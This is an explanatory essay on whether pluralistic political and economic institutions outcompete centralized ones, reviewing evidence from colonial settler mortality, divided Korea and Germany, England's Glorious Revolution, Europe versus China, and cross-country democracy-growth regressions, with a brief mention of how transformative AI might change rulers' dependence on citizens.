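# Do pluralistic power structures outcompete centralized ones, and will that hold with advanced AI?

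## What would it mean for pluralistic power to outcompete centralized power?

A political or economic power structure is pluralistic when several independent actors hold power and can check, replace or compete with one another. It is centralized when one person, body or organization makes the main decisions and others cannot overrule them.

Countries that spread power widely are on average richer. In *Nobel Lecture*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) compared income per person with the World Bank's Rule of Law index, a rough measure of how far general laws limit the arbitrary use of power. The 12 richest countries have about 63 times the income per person of the 11 poorest. The index alone accounts statistically for 56 percent of the variation between countries in the logarithm of income per person. But this correlation doesn't show what causes what. Limits on power may make countries rich,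 wealth may lead countries to limit power, or some outside factor such as geography may cause both.

### Three levels of power

Power can be spread out or concentrated within a state, within an economy, and between states. Within a state, competitive elections, independent courts and a legislature that can refuse the executive spread power. Within an economy, markets spread it by letting many owners decide what to make and what to charge, while planning concentrates it by having an authority decide for them. Between states, power is spread out when there are many rivals and concentrated when one state dominates.

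Power can be pluralistic at one level and centralized at another. A large firm is a hierarchy in which managers assign work to employees, but it operates in a market where customers can leave and competitors can ruin it. An autocracy can also have a market economy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026), the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey, classifies China, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates as closed autocracies and Singapore as an electoral autocracy. All four have large private sectors. Britain in the Second World War had the opposite mix, with an elected parliament and ministries that rationed food and directed workers into war industries. In eighteenth-century Europe, several monarchs who faced few checks at home competed with one another, and none could dominate the rest.

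Evidence about pluralism at one level may be weaker evidence about another. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib define liberalism as market economies under democratic government, and they defend markets and democracy with separate arguments. They argue that prices gather knowledge from millions of people, move goods to those who value them most and reward invention. Their arguments for democracy include the supply of public goods, the correction of errors and peaceful compromise between people who disagree. They cite the Soviet Union as a failure of central planning, and it is good evidence about planning. It is weaker evidence about elections, because the Soviet Union lacked both markets and free elections, and its collapse alone cannot show which absence caused it.

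Power on paper can also differ from power in practice. Acemoglu separates de jure power, which political institutions assign, from de facto power, which comes from money, organization and the ability to threaten violence. A constitution may give a court the final say while the president controls the army. The court counts as an independent holder of power only if it can get its rulings obeyed.

### Inclusive and extractive institutions

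Much of the debate uses another pair of terms, "extractive" and "inclusive" institutions, which Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson popularized. Acemoglu defines institutions broadly to include the economic arrangements that shape incentives and opportunities, such as property rights, contract law and public education. They also include the political arrangements that determine who holds power and what limits it. Extractive institutions take resources and labor from the population, often for a narrow elite. Inclusive institutions protect the property of a broad cross section of society and give those people better opportunities.

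Colonial Barbados shows why the breadth is essential. English planters held their plantations securely, so a survey of planters alone would have found excellent property rights. But most people on the island were enslaved and had no right even to their own labor, let alone to invest or choose an occupation. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore treat Barbados as a leading case of extraction.

Barbados also shows why "pluralistic" and "centralized" do not match "inclusive" and "extractive" exactly. The first pair describes how many independent actors hold power, and the second describes how much of the population the rules serve. The planters had an elected assembly from 1639, so they shared power among themselves while holding nearly absolute power over everyone else.

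The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They provided an explanation for why some countries are rich and others* (2024) describes the best-known illustration, Nogales, a city split by the fence between Arizona and Mexico. The two sides share a climate, many ancestors and much of their culture. North of the fence, property is secure and voters can remove politicians. South of it, organized crime makes it risky to run a company, corrupt politicians are hard to remove, and people are considerably poorer. A review in The New York Review of Books of Acemoglu and Robinson's work mentions two similar pairs, North and South Korea and the former East and West Germany.

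The reviewer accepts that institutions matter but asks why some countries ended up with good ones, and gives most weight to how long a region has had centralized government. Here, "centralized government" means a state that can govern its whole territory, and courts and voters can still check the people who run such a state.

### How researchers measure democracy

Researchers need a score for each country and year to test claims about political systems. Our World in Data's *Democracy data* (2022) compares seven ways of producing one. Polity, long the usual choice, runs from -10 for a hereditary monarchy to 10 for a consolidated democracy, and covers 1800 to 2018. According to Our World in Data, its score combines competitive elections for the chief executive, institutional limits on that executive and competitive political participation. Polity's own researchers assign the scores, mostly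 from academic literature and news reports.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) uses a scale from 0 to 1 and goes back to 1789. It relies on outside experts, usually five or more per question for each country and year since 1900. The experts also rate hypothetical countries, which helps a statistical model adjust for differences between raters and estimate a margin of error. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index covers elections, the freedoms around them, and checks on the executive by courts and the legislature. It is probably the common measure closest to pluralistic power inside a state.

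Other scholars prefer to classify each country as either democratic or not. Baselight's *Boix-Miller-Rosato (BMR) Dichotomous Coding Of Democracy (1800-2020)*, an entry on a data-sharing site, presents one such coding, which covers all sovereign countries and uses a concrete test for democracy. A yes-or-no coding gives each transition a clear date, which makes it easier to study what happened to growth afterwards, but it misses the gradual change that a fine scale picks up. Small differences on a fine scale may be noise, however.

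All the main measures separate Norway and Chile from North Korea and Saudi Arabia. They differ more on cases such as Nigeria today or the United States in the nineteenth century. Hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features (for example, by holding elections that are unfair to the opposition), are especially hard to classify. The measures cover politics inside a state, so a high score does not show that a country has free markets or that the world has a balance of power.

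A four-way classification, Regimes of the World, builds on V-Dem's data. Nord and colleagues give these figures for the end of 2025:

| Regime type | Main features | Countries | People | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 2.3 billion | 28% |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness | 57 | 3.8 billion | 46% |
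| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections | 56 | 1.6 billion | 19% |
| Liberal democracy | The same, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and equal civil liberties | 31 | 0.6 billion | 7% |

That makes 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, with 74 percent of humanity in the autocracies. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. A single large country can also change the population figures a lot. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and 1.4 billion of the people who lost them live in India. The United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, which cut the share of people in Western Europe and North America who live in liberal democracies from 82 to 42 percent.

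When Nord and colleagues weight each country's V-Dem democracy score by the size of its economy, the world average is more than 36 percent below its peak in 2000. This average can fall because autocracies grow faster or because large democracies become less democratic, and the second cause explains the sharp drop from 2024 to 2025. The average therefore tracks how much economic weight democracies carry, but it does not show that autocracy produces more growth.

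Some scholars doubt that democracy has declined much. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) used objective indicators, such as how well incumbents do in elections, instead of expert judgments, and found little evidence of a global decline. Edgell, Medzihorsky and colleagues, a group that includes V-Dem scholars, responded in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that democracy measures have to balance breadth of coverage against the risk of bias. Breadth matters here because the decline that V-Dem's experts report is most widespread in freedom of expression, and election results are a poor measure of censorship. Still, Little and Meng's findings are a reason to be less certain about the size of the recent decline than about the broad division between regimes.

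### What "outcompete" can mean

The claim that pluralistic systems outcompete centralized ones can refer to at least five kinds of success:

- Higher income per person, or faster growth. These differ, since a poor autocracy can grow quickly for years and remain poor.
- Victory in war. A high winning rate may reflect strength, or only care in choosing which wars to fight.
- Innovation. A country that invents little may still keep up for a long time by copying.
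- Survival. By this test hereditary monarchy, which lasted in Egypt for most of three thousand years, has a better record than any modern democracy.
- Imitation, when people elsewhere adopt the system because they admire it or its results.

*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) describes an "evolutionary advantage" of democracy that draws on several of these. It reviews research on why democracies last and finds three areas where they seem to have done better: economic development and innovation, war, and the ability to adapt by making well-informed decisions. The economic evidence includes an estimate that GDP per person rises by about 20 percent after a country democratizes.

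Success of one kind does not guarantee success of other kinds. The Soviet Union helped defeat Germany, put the first satellite into orbit and inspired imitators from Cuba to Vietnam. It later stagnated and collapsed. Observers in 1960 and 1992 could have reached opposite conclusions about Soviet planning, each with good evidence.

One system can displace another in several ways, of which conquest is the most direct. European colonizers took over or set up extractive institutions in much of the world. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says they did so particularly where the local population was dense and few Europeans settled. Another way is imitation, which may explain part of the wave of democratization that began in Portugal in 1974, although protest and economic crisis at home also bring governments down. Nord and colleagues cite a count of 149 episodes of democratization in 110 countries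 between 1970 and 2024.

Migration can also weaken centralized rule, though less visibly. Pure coercion fails when subjects can move out of the ruler's reach, according to a Cato Institute review of the political scientist David Stasavage's history of democracy. In Acemoglu's colonial example, attempts to impose extractive rule on poorer European settlers failed in what became the United States and Australia, partly because the settlers could leave for the open frontier.

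Systems also break down or give way from within. The Soviet Union collapsed, and Sweden's elite accepted general suffrage in December 1918 after extensive rioting. Democracies are vulnerable too, and most of the recent losses in V-Dem's counts came without a foreign invasion.

None of these routes reliably favors the system that is best for the people who live under it. Conquest favors military strength. A ruler who imitates a neighbor may copy whatever keeps rulers in office. Migration comes closest to reflecting which system people prefer, but only when they can afford to leave and another country will let them in. So a system can spread without being better for people, as extractive colonial rule did.

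A system can also be better without spreading. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes one reason, which the Nobel laureates call the commitment problem. Suppose inclusive institutions would benefit everyone in the long run, including the elite. The elite could promise economic reform while staying in power, but the population has no reason to believe the promise, since the elite could reverse the reform later. The population could promise to compensate the elite for giving up power, but the elite has no reason to believe that either. Because neither side can bind itself to its promise, both may stay in a poorer arrangement for generations.

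### Why democracy became common so late

The first states appeared around 3400 BC. Most states since then have been autocratic, and democracy became common only in the last two centuries. Even in 1975, V-Dem counts only 36 democracies. If shared power makes a country richer and stronger, it is puzzling that democracy took so long to spread.

Recent archaeology somewhat reduces the puzzle. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues) used archaeological remains and texts to score 40 cases from 31 societies on how concentrated power was and how far citizens took part. Feinman said in a Field Museum statement (2026) that the team found societies elsewhere as democratic as Athens and republican Rome. These cases can't show what share of all early states were autocratic, but they count against the idea that shared rule was unique to Greece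 and Rome.

Rule with a council was older and more widespread still. Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, argue that it arose independently in a large fraction of human societies. In their explanation, a ruler who did not know how much the land produced had trouble deciding how much tax to collect, and a council of people who did know could help in return for a say in government. A ruler whose bureaucracy could measure the harvest needed the council less. These councils fell well short of modern democracy, in which nearly every adult can vote. Mass democracy in large states is a development of the last two centuries.

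The tax argument suggests that rulers share power when they need something only other people can provide. Von Knebel makes a similar argument about modern democracy, in which rulers need educated workers and mass armies rather than knowledge about harvests. On this view, the advantage of pluralistic power depends on conditions that can change.

Transformative AI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at a scale that changes the whole economy. It reopens the question because it could end rulers' dependence on workers and soldiers and help central authorities process information. For these reasons, von Knebel warns that democracy may recede, whereas Goldstein and Salib expect the main arguments for markets and democracy to hold.

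## Did inclusive institutions make countries rich over the long run?

To separate cause from correlation, historians and economists have looked for places that received different institutions for reasons unrelated to how rich they would become.

### Settler mortality and colonial institutions

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) is the most influential attempt to answer this question. It starts from the fact that Europeans died at very different rates in different colonies, mostly from malaria and yellow fever. In the first year of the Sierra Leone Company, 72 percent of its European settlers died. Many Europeans settled in colonies where they could survive, such as New Zealand, and pressed for the property rights and elected assemblies they knew from home. In the deadlier colonies, the colonial power tended to set up an extractive state.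 The paper argues that these extractive institutions often outlived independence because the new elites inherited the means of extraction and found them profitable.

This makes settler mortality a possible example of what economists call an instrument, a variable that affects the suspected cause (institutions) and affects the outcome (income today) only through that cause. This second condition is called the exclusion restriction. Disease could violate it if, for example, malaria also made local people too sick to prosper. "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" argues that adults who grew up with these diseases had mostly acquired immunity. In Bengal and Madras, local troops serving with the British army died at rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000 a year, slightly below the rate for British troops in Britain, while British troops stationed in the two regions died at rates between 70 and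 170.

The two-stage calculation covers 64 former colonies. It measures institutions using a commercial firm's 0-to-10 rating of how safe investments were from government seizure between 1985 and 1995.

- First stage: protection from seizure = constant + β × log(settler mortality)
- Second stage: log(income per person) = constant + α × (protection predicted by the first stage)

The first stage keeps only the part of today's institutions rating that settler mortality predicts, and the second stage estimates how income varies with that part. The estimate of β is -0.61, meaning that each additional log unit of mortality goes with a fall of 0.61 in the rating. Mortality alone accounts for 27 percent of the variation in the rating. Each additional log unit of mortality also goes with a fall of about 0.57 in log income. With a single instrument, the estimate of α is the ratio of the fall in log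 income to the fall in the rating, or about 0.94. The method attributes the whole fall in income to institutions, which is why the exclusion restriction matters so much.

An α of 0.94 is a large effect. Nigeria scored 5.6 on the rating and Chile 7.8, and Chile was more than 11 times as rich. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that raising Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could increase its income as much as sevenfold in the long run. They treat this as an upper bound because the ratings contain errors. In the working-paper version, they attribute about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

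The size of the effect depends on which countries the sample includes. Without the African countries, α drops to 0.58, close to the 0.52 that a simple regression gives for the full sample. Among African countries alone, the effect is not statistically significant. α rises to 1.28 without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so the result does not depend on them.

The rating also measures only one part of pluralistic power, whether investors' property is safe. Property can be safe without competitive elections, and Acemoglu and colleagues count Hong Kong and Singapore among the colonies that received good institutions. They report similar results when they use limits on the executive instead, but their main evidence is about secure property more than democracy.

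### The dispute over the mortality data

Albouy (2012), in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, traced the mortality figures to their sources and found that only 28 of the 64 countries have a rate from their own territory. For the other 36, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used rates from places they judged to have similar diseases, and some of those judgments are hard to defend. For example, three rates, of 2,940, 400 and 280 deaths per 1,000 soldiers a year, all come from French campaigns in western Mali. (A rate can exceed 1,000 because it is calculated as if each soldier who dies were replaced.) The original study used the highest rate for Mali, the middle one for Niger and the lowest for five other countries, including Angola and Uganda. The rates for 16 Latin American countries are based on 19 deaths among bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match the death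 rate of French soldiers in Mexico.

Albouy also objected to mixing death rates from soldiers in barracks with those from soldiers on campaign, who often lacked clean water and shelter and so died of disease far more often. The data used barracks rates for the United States and Canada but more often used campaign rates for poorer countries, which would make the link between mortality and bad institutions look stronger than it was. When Albouy dropped the borrowed rates and adjusted for whether the remaining rates came from campaigns or African laborers, β shrank from -0.61 to -0.35 and no longer differed significantly from zero. This also undermines α, which is calculated by dividing by β. If β could be zero, α could take almost any value, and many of Albouy's corrected confidence intervals for α are infinite.

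Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, agreed that some of the African rates were too high. They capped every rate at 250 per 1,000, a nineteenth-century estimate for West Africa, which Europeans considered the world's deadliest region for them. The cap strengthened β to -0.94, and the result then held even in Albouy's sample of 28 countries. They also objected to discarding nearly 60 percent of the data when naval records and life-insurance premiums offered separate evidence on Latin America. Finally, they argued that soldiers on most colonial campaigns did much the same things as soldiers at other times, and that Albouy had classified the campaigns inconsistently.

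The cap on death rates is a reasonable choice, although Albouy calls it ad hoc and it does remove much of the variation within Africa. A family deciding whether to emigrate would hardly care whether the death rate was 250 or 2,940, and Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson found similar results with caps of 100, 350 and 400. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even with the original data, the reply's confidence interval for α extends to infinity once the regression controls for both continent and latitude.

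Newer statistical methods have not resolved the dispute. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) could not reject settler mortality as a valid instrument, but a flawed instrument can pass such a test. *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) also used settler mortality as the instrument. It allowed the relationship between institutions and income to curve, and found a nearly straight line with a slope close to the original estimate. *Inference After Model Refutation* (2026) still describes the historical case for the instrument as disputed, and allows for a direct effect of mortality on income.

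Another problem for this kind of research is that neighboring countries resemble one another, so 64 countries provide much less information than 64 independent observations would. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied gradually across a map. Standard methods found a statistically significant relationship in 38 percent of cases, when they should have found one in about 5 percent. Conley and Kelly then reanalyzed 30 published studies that link modern outcomes to the distant past. Only two remained significant at the 5 percent level, though the effects in the others could still be real. They name the settler mortality study as a notable example of this literature, but stress that they are not trying to disprove individual papers.

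### Did education come first?

After Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel in 2024, a blog post titled *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024) relayed a complaint that their data fit other theories equally well. The best-known rival theory emphasizes education. Glaeser, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2004), in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, argued that settlers mainly brought human capital to the colonies, meaning their own schooling and skills. If so, low settler mortality could have made a country rich through education, which would violate the exclusion restriction. In their regressions, a country's initial level of schooling predicted its later growth, but initial limits on the executive did not. They concluded that poor countries often escape poverty through good policies, sometimes under dictators, and improve their political institutions afterwards.

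They also doubted that the usual ratings measure institutions at all. A rating of low seizure risk may mean that courts and a legislature would stop a ruler from taking property, or only that the current ruler has chosen not to. Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew scored well although one party dominated its politics. This objection matters because the case for pluralistic power depends on rulers facing limits they cannot set aside.

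Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson (2014) answered the claim about education in *Institutions, Human Capital and Development*. They found that Europeans in the Americas seem to have brought more schooling per person to the extractive colonies than to the settler colonies. They argued that the United States is more educated than Peru or Mexico today because it later built institutions that supported mass schooling.

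They also thought the apparent effect of education was too big to be real. Across countries, an extra year of average schooling goes with 25 to 35 percent more income per person, but an extra year typically raises an individual's own earnings by only 6 to 10 percent. The difference could exist because educated workers also make other people more productive, but studies that look for such spillovers find little. The paper used the historical presence of Protestant missionaries, who founded schools partly so that people could read the Bible, as an instrument for education. After also accounting for institutions, the estimated effect of a year of schooling often fell to between 6 and 10 percent.

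This is good evidence that education isn't the main reason some countries became rich. But Acemoglu and colleagues again use settler mortality as one source of variation in institutions, so doubts about the mortality data apply here too. This kind of regression also can't show whether a ruler who respects property is forced to do so.

### Divided countries

Evidence from the partitions of Korea and Germany avoids the problem of old mortality records. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union split Korea at the 38th parallel, dividing a people who had shared a language and a government for centuries. The north had most of the heavy industry and hydroelectric power. For 2023, the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimated annual income per person at about 1.6 million won in the North and 47 million won in the South, roughly 30 times as much. The estimate is rough because North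 Korea publishes very little economic data. But even if the North were three times as rich as estimated, the South would still be about ten times as rich as the North.

The German gap was smaller. According to the German government's 2019 report on unification, output per person in the east was 43 percent of the western level in 1990 and 75 percent in 2018. By then the east had spent almost three decades under western law and had received large transfers from western taxpayers.

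Climate, ancestry and ancient culture cannot plausibly explain gaps this wide between people who had recently lived in one country. But the two halves differed in many ways after partition. South Korea had private firms and export markets, but it also had authoritarian rulers for most of its fastest growth. General Park Chung-hee seized power in 1961 and ruled until 1979, and competitive presidential elections returned only in 1987. Glaeser and co-authors used Korea to support their own view, since the South grew under a dictator who chose better policies, and democracy came later. Like the Soviet collapse, the comparison is stronger evidence against central planning than for elections.

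Outside powers also treated the two sides differently. American aid supported South Korea in its early years, while the Soviet Union dismantled many East German factories as reparations. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, showed that the two parts of Germany already differed in several social and economic ways before the Second World War, and that about a fifth of the East German population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who left differed from those who stayed, so the later gap partly reflects who lived where. But many left because of the system, so the loss of their skills was one of its effects.

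### Credible borrowing in England

England in the late seventeenth century comes closer to isolating the effect of limits on a ruler, because it had private property and markets both before and after those limits took effect. Before then, its kings had trouble borrowing because nobody could force them to repay. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on much of the crown's debt. Lenders who expect a ruler to default demand high interest or refuse to lend.

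North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 solved this problem. Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, gained firmer control over taxes and spending, and later took away the crown's power to dismiss judges at will. The crown could now default only with the cooperation of a Parliament in which lenders and their allies had influence, and a king who ignored these limits risked being deposed as James II had been. Because the crown had given up the power to break its promises, it could borrow the money to fight France, a much larger country. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest on long-term government loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s.

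The timing fits this account imperfectly. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after 1688. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, so cheaper credit abroad may explain part of the eventual fall. Stasavage (2002) argued that borrowing costs depended on which party controlled Parliament, and that credit was cheaper under the Whigs, whose supporters included many government creditors. If that is right, Parliament's formal powers were not enough to lower borrowing costs, and lenders also needed political allies strong enough to use those powers.

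It is harder to show that cheap government credit led to national wealth. Clark (1996), in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, examined returns on land and found no break in 1688. Private owners seem to have felt secure long before the revolution that year, and the Industrial Revolution began more than two generations after it. The political change may have mattered more for the power of the state than for everyday investment. England also had an unusually effective central tax administration, without which Parliament's promises to lenders would have been worth little. Its success therefore came from combining limits on the ruler with a strong central state.

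### Fragmented Europe and unified China

War with France was one reason England needed to borrow so much, and several historians think such rivalry explains much of Europe's rise. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel notes that Rome at its height ruled most of Europe's population and that no later state came close. China, by contrast, reunified repeatedly after its empires fell. Scheidel argues that Europe's failure to rebuild a Roman-style empire made modern growth possible, because no single ruler could control the whole continent.

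People and money could leave a bad ruler. After Louis XIV withdrew toleration from French Protestants in 1685, well over 100,000 of them fled, and many took their skills to England, the Dutch Republic and Prussia. Rulers who drove out productive subjects strengthened their rivals. Competition also gave monarchs a reason to adopt better weapons, ships and ways of taxing, even when they disliked change.

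Fragmentation also meant that no single ruler could block a project across all of Europe. Portugal turned Columbus down, and Spain later paid for his voyage. The Ming court sent large fleets as far as East Africa but ended the voyages in the 1430s, and China had no rival court to continue them.

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr applies the argument to ideas. Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris, and John Locke took refuge in the Dutch Republic. European scholars shared Latin, exchanged letters and read books from across the continent, so a thinker could escape a local censor and keep an international readership. Without these links, writers in small states would have had small audiences. Mokyr's explanation therefore requires both political division and a shared intellectual community.

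*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) offers a model of why China unified and Europe did not. In their model, China faced one severe threat, from the steppe to its north, which a single large state could meet most efficiently. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions, and one distant capital could not defend every frontier well. Unity also allowed China to keep taxes lower, and its population grew faster in peacetime. But when the center failed, the damage spread across the whole empire, whereas a disaster in one part of Europe left other states intact. Ko, Koyama and Sng suggest that steadier growth gave Europe a better chance of building on its earlier gains.

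Europe's division into rival states gave it this resilience but also did Europeans great harm. The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. Britain and France were at war with each other for nearly half the years between 1689 and 1815. Every state paid for its own army and customs posts, and merchants on the Rhine paid toll after toll. The same rivalry drove European states to conquer and enslave people overseas, who suffered much of the harm and received few of the benefits.

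Fragmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before it pulled ahead. Eighteenth-century India was also divided and did not industrialize. Within Europe, Britain had a large unified home market and overtook the much more fragmented German and Italian lands. Pomeranz (2000), in *The Great Divergence*, argued that China's richest region, the Yangzi delta, kept pace with England until the late eighteenth century, when England gained from nearby coal and from land in the Americas. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, estimated that the delta was behind the leading parts of Europe by about 1700. The earlier date means that coal-powered industry explains less of the divergence, but it does not show that fragmentation caused it.

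No statistical test can separate these explanations, because there is only one Europe and one China to compare. The argument that people could leave for another state, and that no single ruler could veto a project everywhere, is still persuasive because we can identify specific people and projects that benefited. But it mainly supports dividing power between states rather than within them.

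## Do democracies grow faster than autocracies in modern data?

Economists can test the effect of elections more directly with modern data than with historical evidence. Many countries have become democratic since 1960, and some have returned to autocracy, so economists can compare the same country's income before and after the change.

### Income before and after democratization

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), the most influential comparison of this kind, covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and classifies each as democratic or not in each year. A country generally counted as democratic if it scored above zero on the Polity index and Freedom House, which rates political rights, considered it at least "partially free." Requiring both sources to agree made it less likely that a coding error would look like a change of regime. This method identified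 122 democratizations and 71 reversals.

Average income per person over the period, in 2000 dollars, was $8,149 in the democracies and $2,074 in the other countries. Much of that gap could come from geography, history or culture. Comparing each country with itself at different times removes the effect of any influence that stays constant.

But before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. On average, income dips shortly before a country democratizes, probably because recessions weaken dictators. Indonesia's President Suharto, for example, resigned in 1998 during a severe financial crisis. Economists who measure growth from the bottom of the recession may credit democracy with an ordinary recovery, while those who compare average income before and after may make democracy look bad because it started from a low point. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this dip explains some of the disagreement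 among earlier studies.

Their main regression deals with the dip by including each country's income in the previous four years:

y(c,t) = β × D(c,t) + γ₁ × y(c,t−1) + γ₂ × y(c,t−2) + γ₃ × y(c,t−3) + γ₄ × y(c,t−4) + α(c) + δ(t) + ε(c,t)

Here y(c,t) is the logarithm of income per person in country c and year t, and D is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise. The country effect α accounts for whatever stays constant in a country over time, and the year effect δ accounts for shocks that affect all countries alike. The error term ε contains everything else.

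The estimate of β is 0.787 when log income is multiplied by 100, so income is about 0.8 percent higher in the first year of democracy. The effect then grows because higher income in one year raises income in the next. The coefficients on past income are 1.238, -0.207, -0.026 and -0.043. The effect is therefore 0.787 + 1.238 × 0.787, or about 1.8 percent, in the second year and about 2.8 percent in the third.

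If the country stays democratic, the effect eventually levels off at some value L. At that point L is the same every year, so L = β + (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + γ₄) × L. The four lag coefficients add up to 0.963 before rounding, which gives:

L = β / (1 − sum of the lag coefficients) = 0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21 percent

The gain after 25 years is about 17 percent, which is most of the long-run effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run effect is about 7 to 35 percent.

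The division also makes the result fragile. The denominator is only 0.037, so a small change in the sum of the lag coefficients changes the answer a lot. Acemoglu and colleagues report many versions of the regression, including these:

| Version | Democracy coefficient | Sum of lag coefficients | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of past income | 0.973 | 0.973 | 36% |
| Four years of past income (preferred) | 0.787 | 0.963 | 21% |
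| Preferred version, plus past trade | 0.595 | 0.959 | 15% |
| Preferred version, plus a separate trend for each country | 0.91 | 0.85 | 6% |

The version that allows each country its own steady growth rate appears only in a footnote. In it, the long-run effect shrinks to 6 percent, even though the democracy coefficient is larger. That test may be too strict, since a country-specific trend can absorb slow gains that democracy caused. But it shows how much the 20 percent figure depends on assumptions about how long a rise in income lasts.

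### Waves of democracy as a natural experiment

The main regression assumes that democratizing countries were not already about to grow faster than others with similar recent incomes. A growing middle class could break this assumption by both demanding elections and starting new businesses.

To address this, Acemoglu and colleagues used the fact that democracy tends to spread in regional waves. Much of Latin America became autocratic in the 1970s and democratic again in the 1980s and early 1990s, and the fall of the Soviet Union set off another wave. Their instrument for each country is the share of democracies among the other countries in its region that began the period with the same kind of regime. A growing middle class in one country would not normally democratize all its neighbors.

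The preferred version of this method gives a long-run effect of about 32 percent, but its standard error is 17 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval reaches slightly below zero. The exclusion restriction is also doubtful, because the Soviet collapse disrupted trade across a whole region at the same time as it changed governments. The estimate remains large, at 36 percent, when the regression includes separate terms for the Soviet bloc around 1990, and is 25 percent after adjusting for regional income, trade and unrest.

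Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar result with a different method, comparing new democracies with autocracies that had similar recent income histories. The two groups did not differ noticeably before the transition, but the new democracies were about 24 percent richer 20 to 24 years afterwards. Reversals to autocracy reduced income by a similar amount, which makes it less likely that regime change in either direction is good for growth.

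### How democracy might raise income

In the main regression's long-run estimates, tax revenue as a share of GDP rose by about a sixth after democratization, school enrollment rose by a fifth or more, and child mortality fell by over a quarter. Investment also rose, riots and revolts became less common, and governments adopted more market reforms. These estimates adjust for past income, but they can't prove that schooling or health caused the later growth, because growth may also improve both.

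Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy had no clear effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. This suggests that the gain came mainly from more investment in equipment, health and skills, and gives little direct support to the idea that democracies grow faster because they innovate more.

The gain from democratizing did not depend on how rich a country was at the time, contrary to the common claim that poor countries need a dictator first. It was somewhat larger where more people had attended secondary school.

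Elections, limits on the executive and political participation usually improve together after a transition, so the study cannot show which matters most. Its yes-or-no measure of democracy also leaves out much of what Acemoglu and Robinson mean by inclusive institutions. According to the paper, democratizing North Korea by this measure would bring it closer to the average of the sample's electoral democracies, which include Bangladesh and Nepal, but would not turn it into South Korea.

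### A smaller average and a wide spread

The regressions above estimate a single effect of democracy for all countries. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, used the same data but let the effect differ by country. He ran a separate regression for each of 61 countries that changed regime and averaged the results. To account for world events, he included the average income, investment and trade of countries that never became democratic, such as China and Vietnam. He let these events affect each country differently, so a financial crisis could hit Greece harder than Chile.

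The average long-run gain was about 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17 percent. Three other codings of democracy gave averages between 7 and 12 percent. Gains varied widely across countries, from about 11 percent in the middle of the distribution to 31 percent near the top. Near the bottom, the effect was slightly negative but not statistically different from zero. A statistically clear gain took around 20 years of democracy to appear.

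Letting the effect vary across countries also matters for the regional-wave method. If democracy helps some countries more than others, a regression that assumes one common effect leaves those differences in its error term. The instrument predicts which countries are democratic, so it will also be correlated with those differences and so is not valid.

Eberhardt also tested how much each result depended on a few observations. Dropping 3 to 7 percent of the data was enough to make the regional-wave estimates statistically insignificant. In another test, dropping three or four countries, mostly in Central Asia, did the same. His own estimate remained significant until he dropped roughly a third or more of the data. The loss of significance is a good reason to put less weight on the 32 percent estimate, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero.

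His lower figure leaves out 16 countries, including Russia, Ukraine and several other post-communist states, because the method needs many years of data per country. When he used a simpler version that included ten of the 16, the average fell to about 8 percent.

The wider literature has moved from finding no effect toward finding a small positive one. Doucouliagos and Ulubasoglu (2006) combined 470 estimates from 81 papers and concluded that democracy had no direct effect on growth. Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni (2020) covered 188 studies and found a positive direct effect about a third as large as that of human capital. They also found a stronger effect in papers published too late for the 2006 review.

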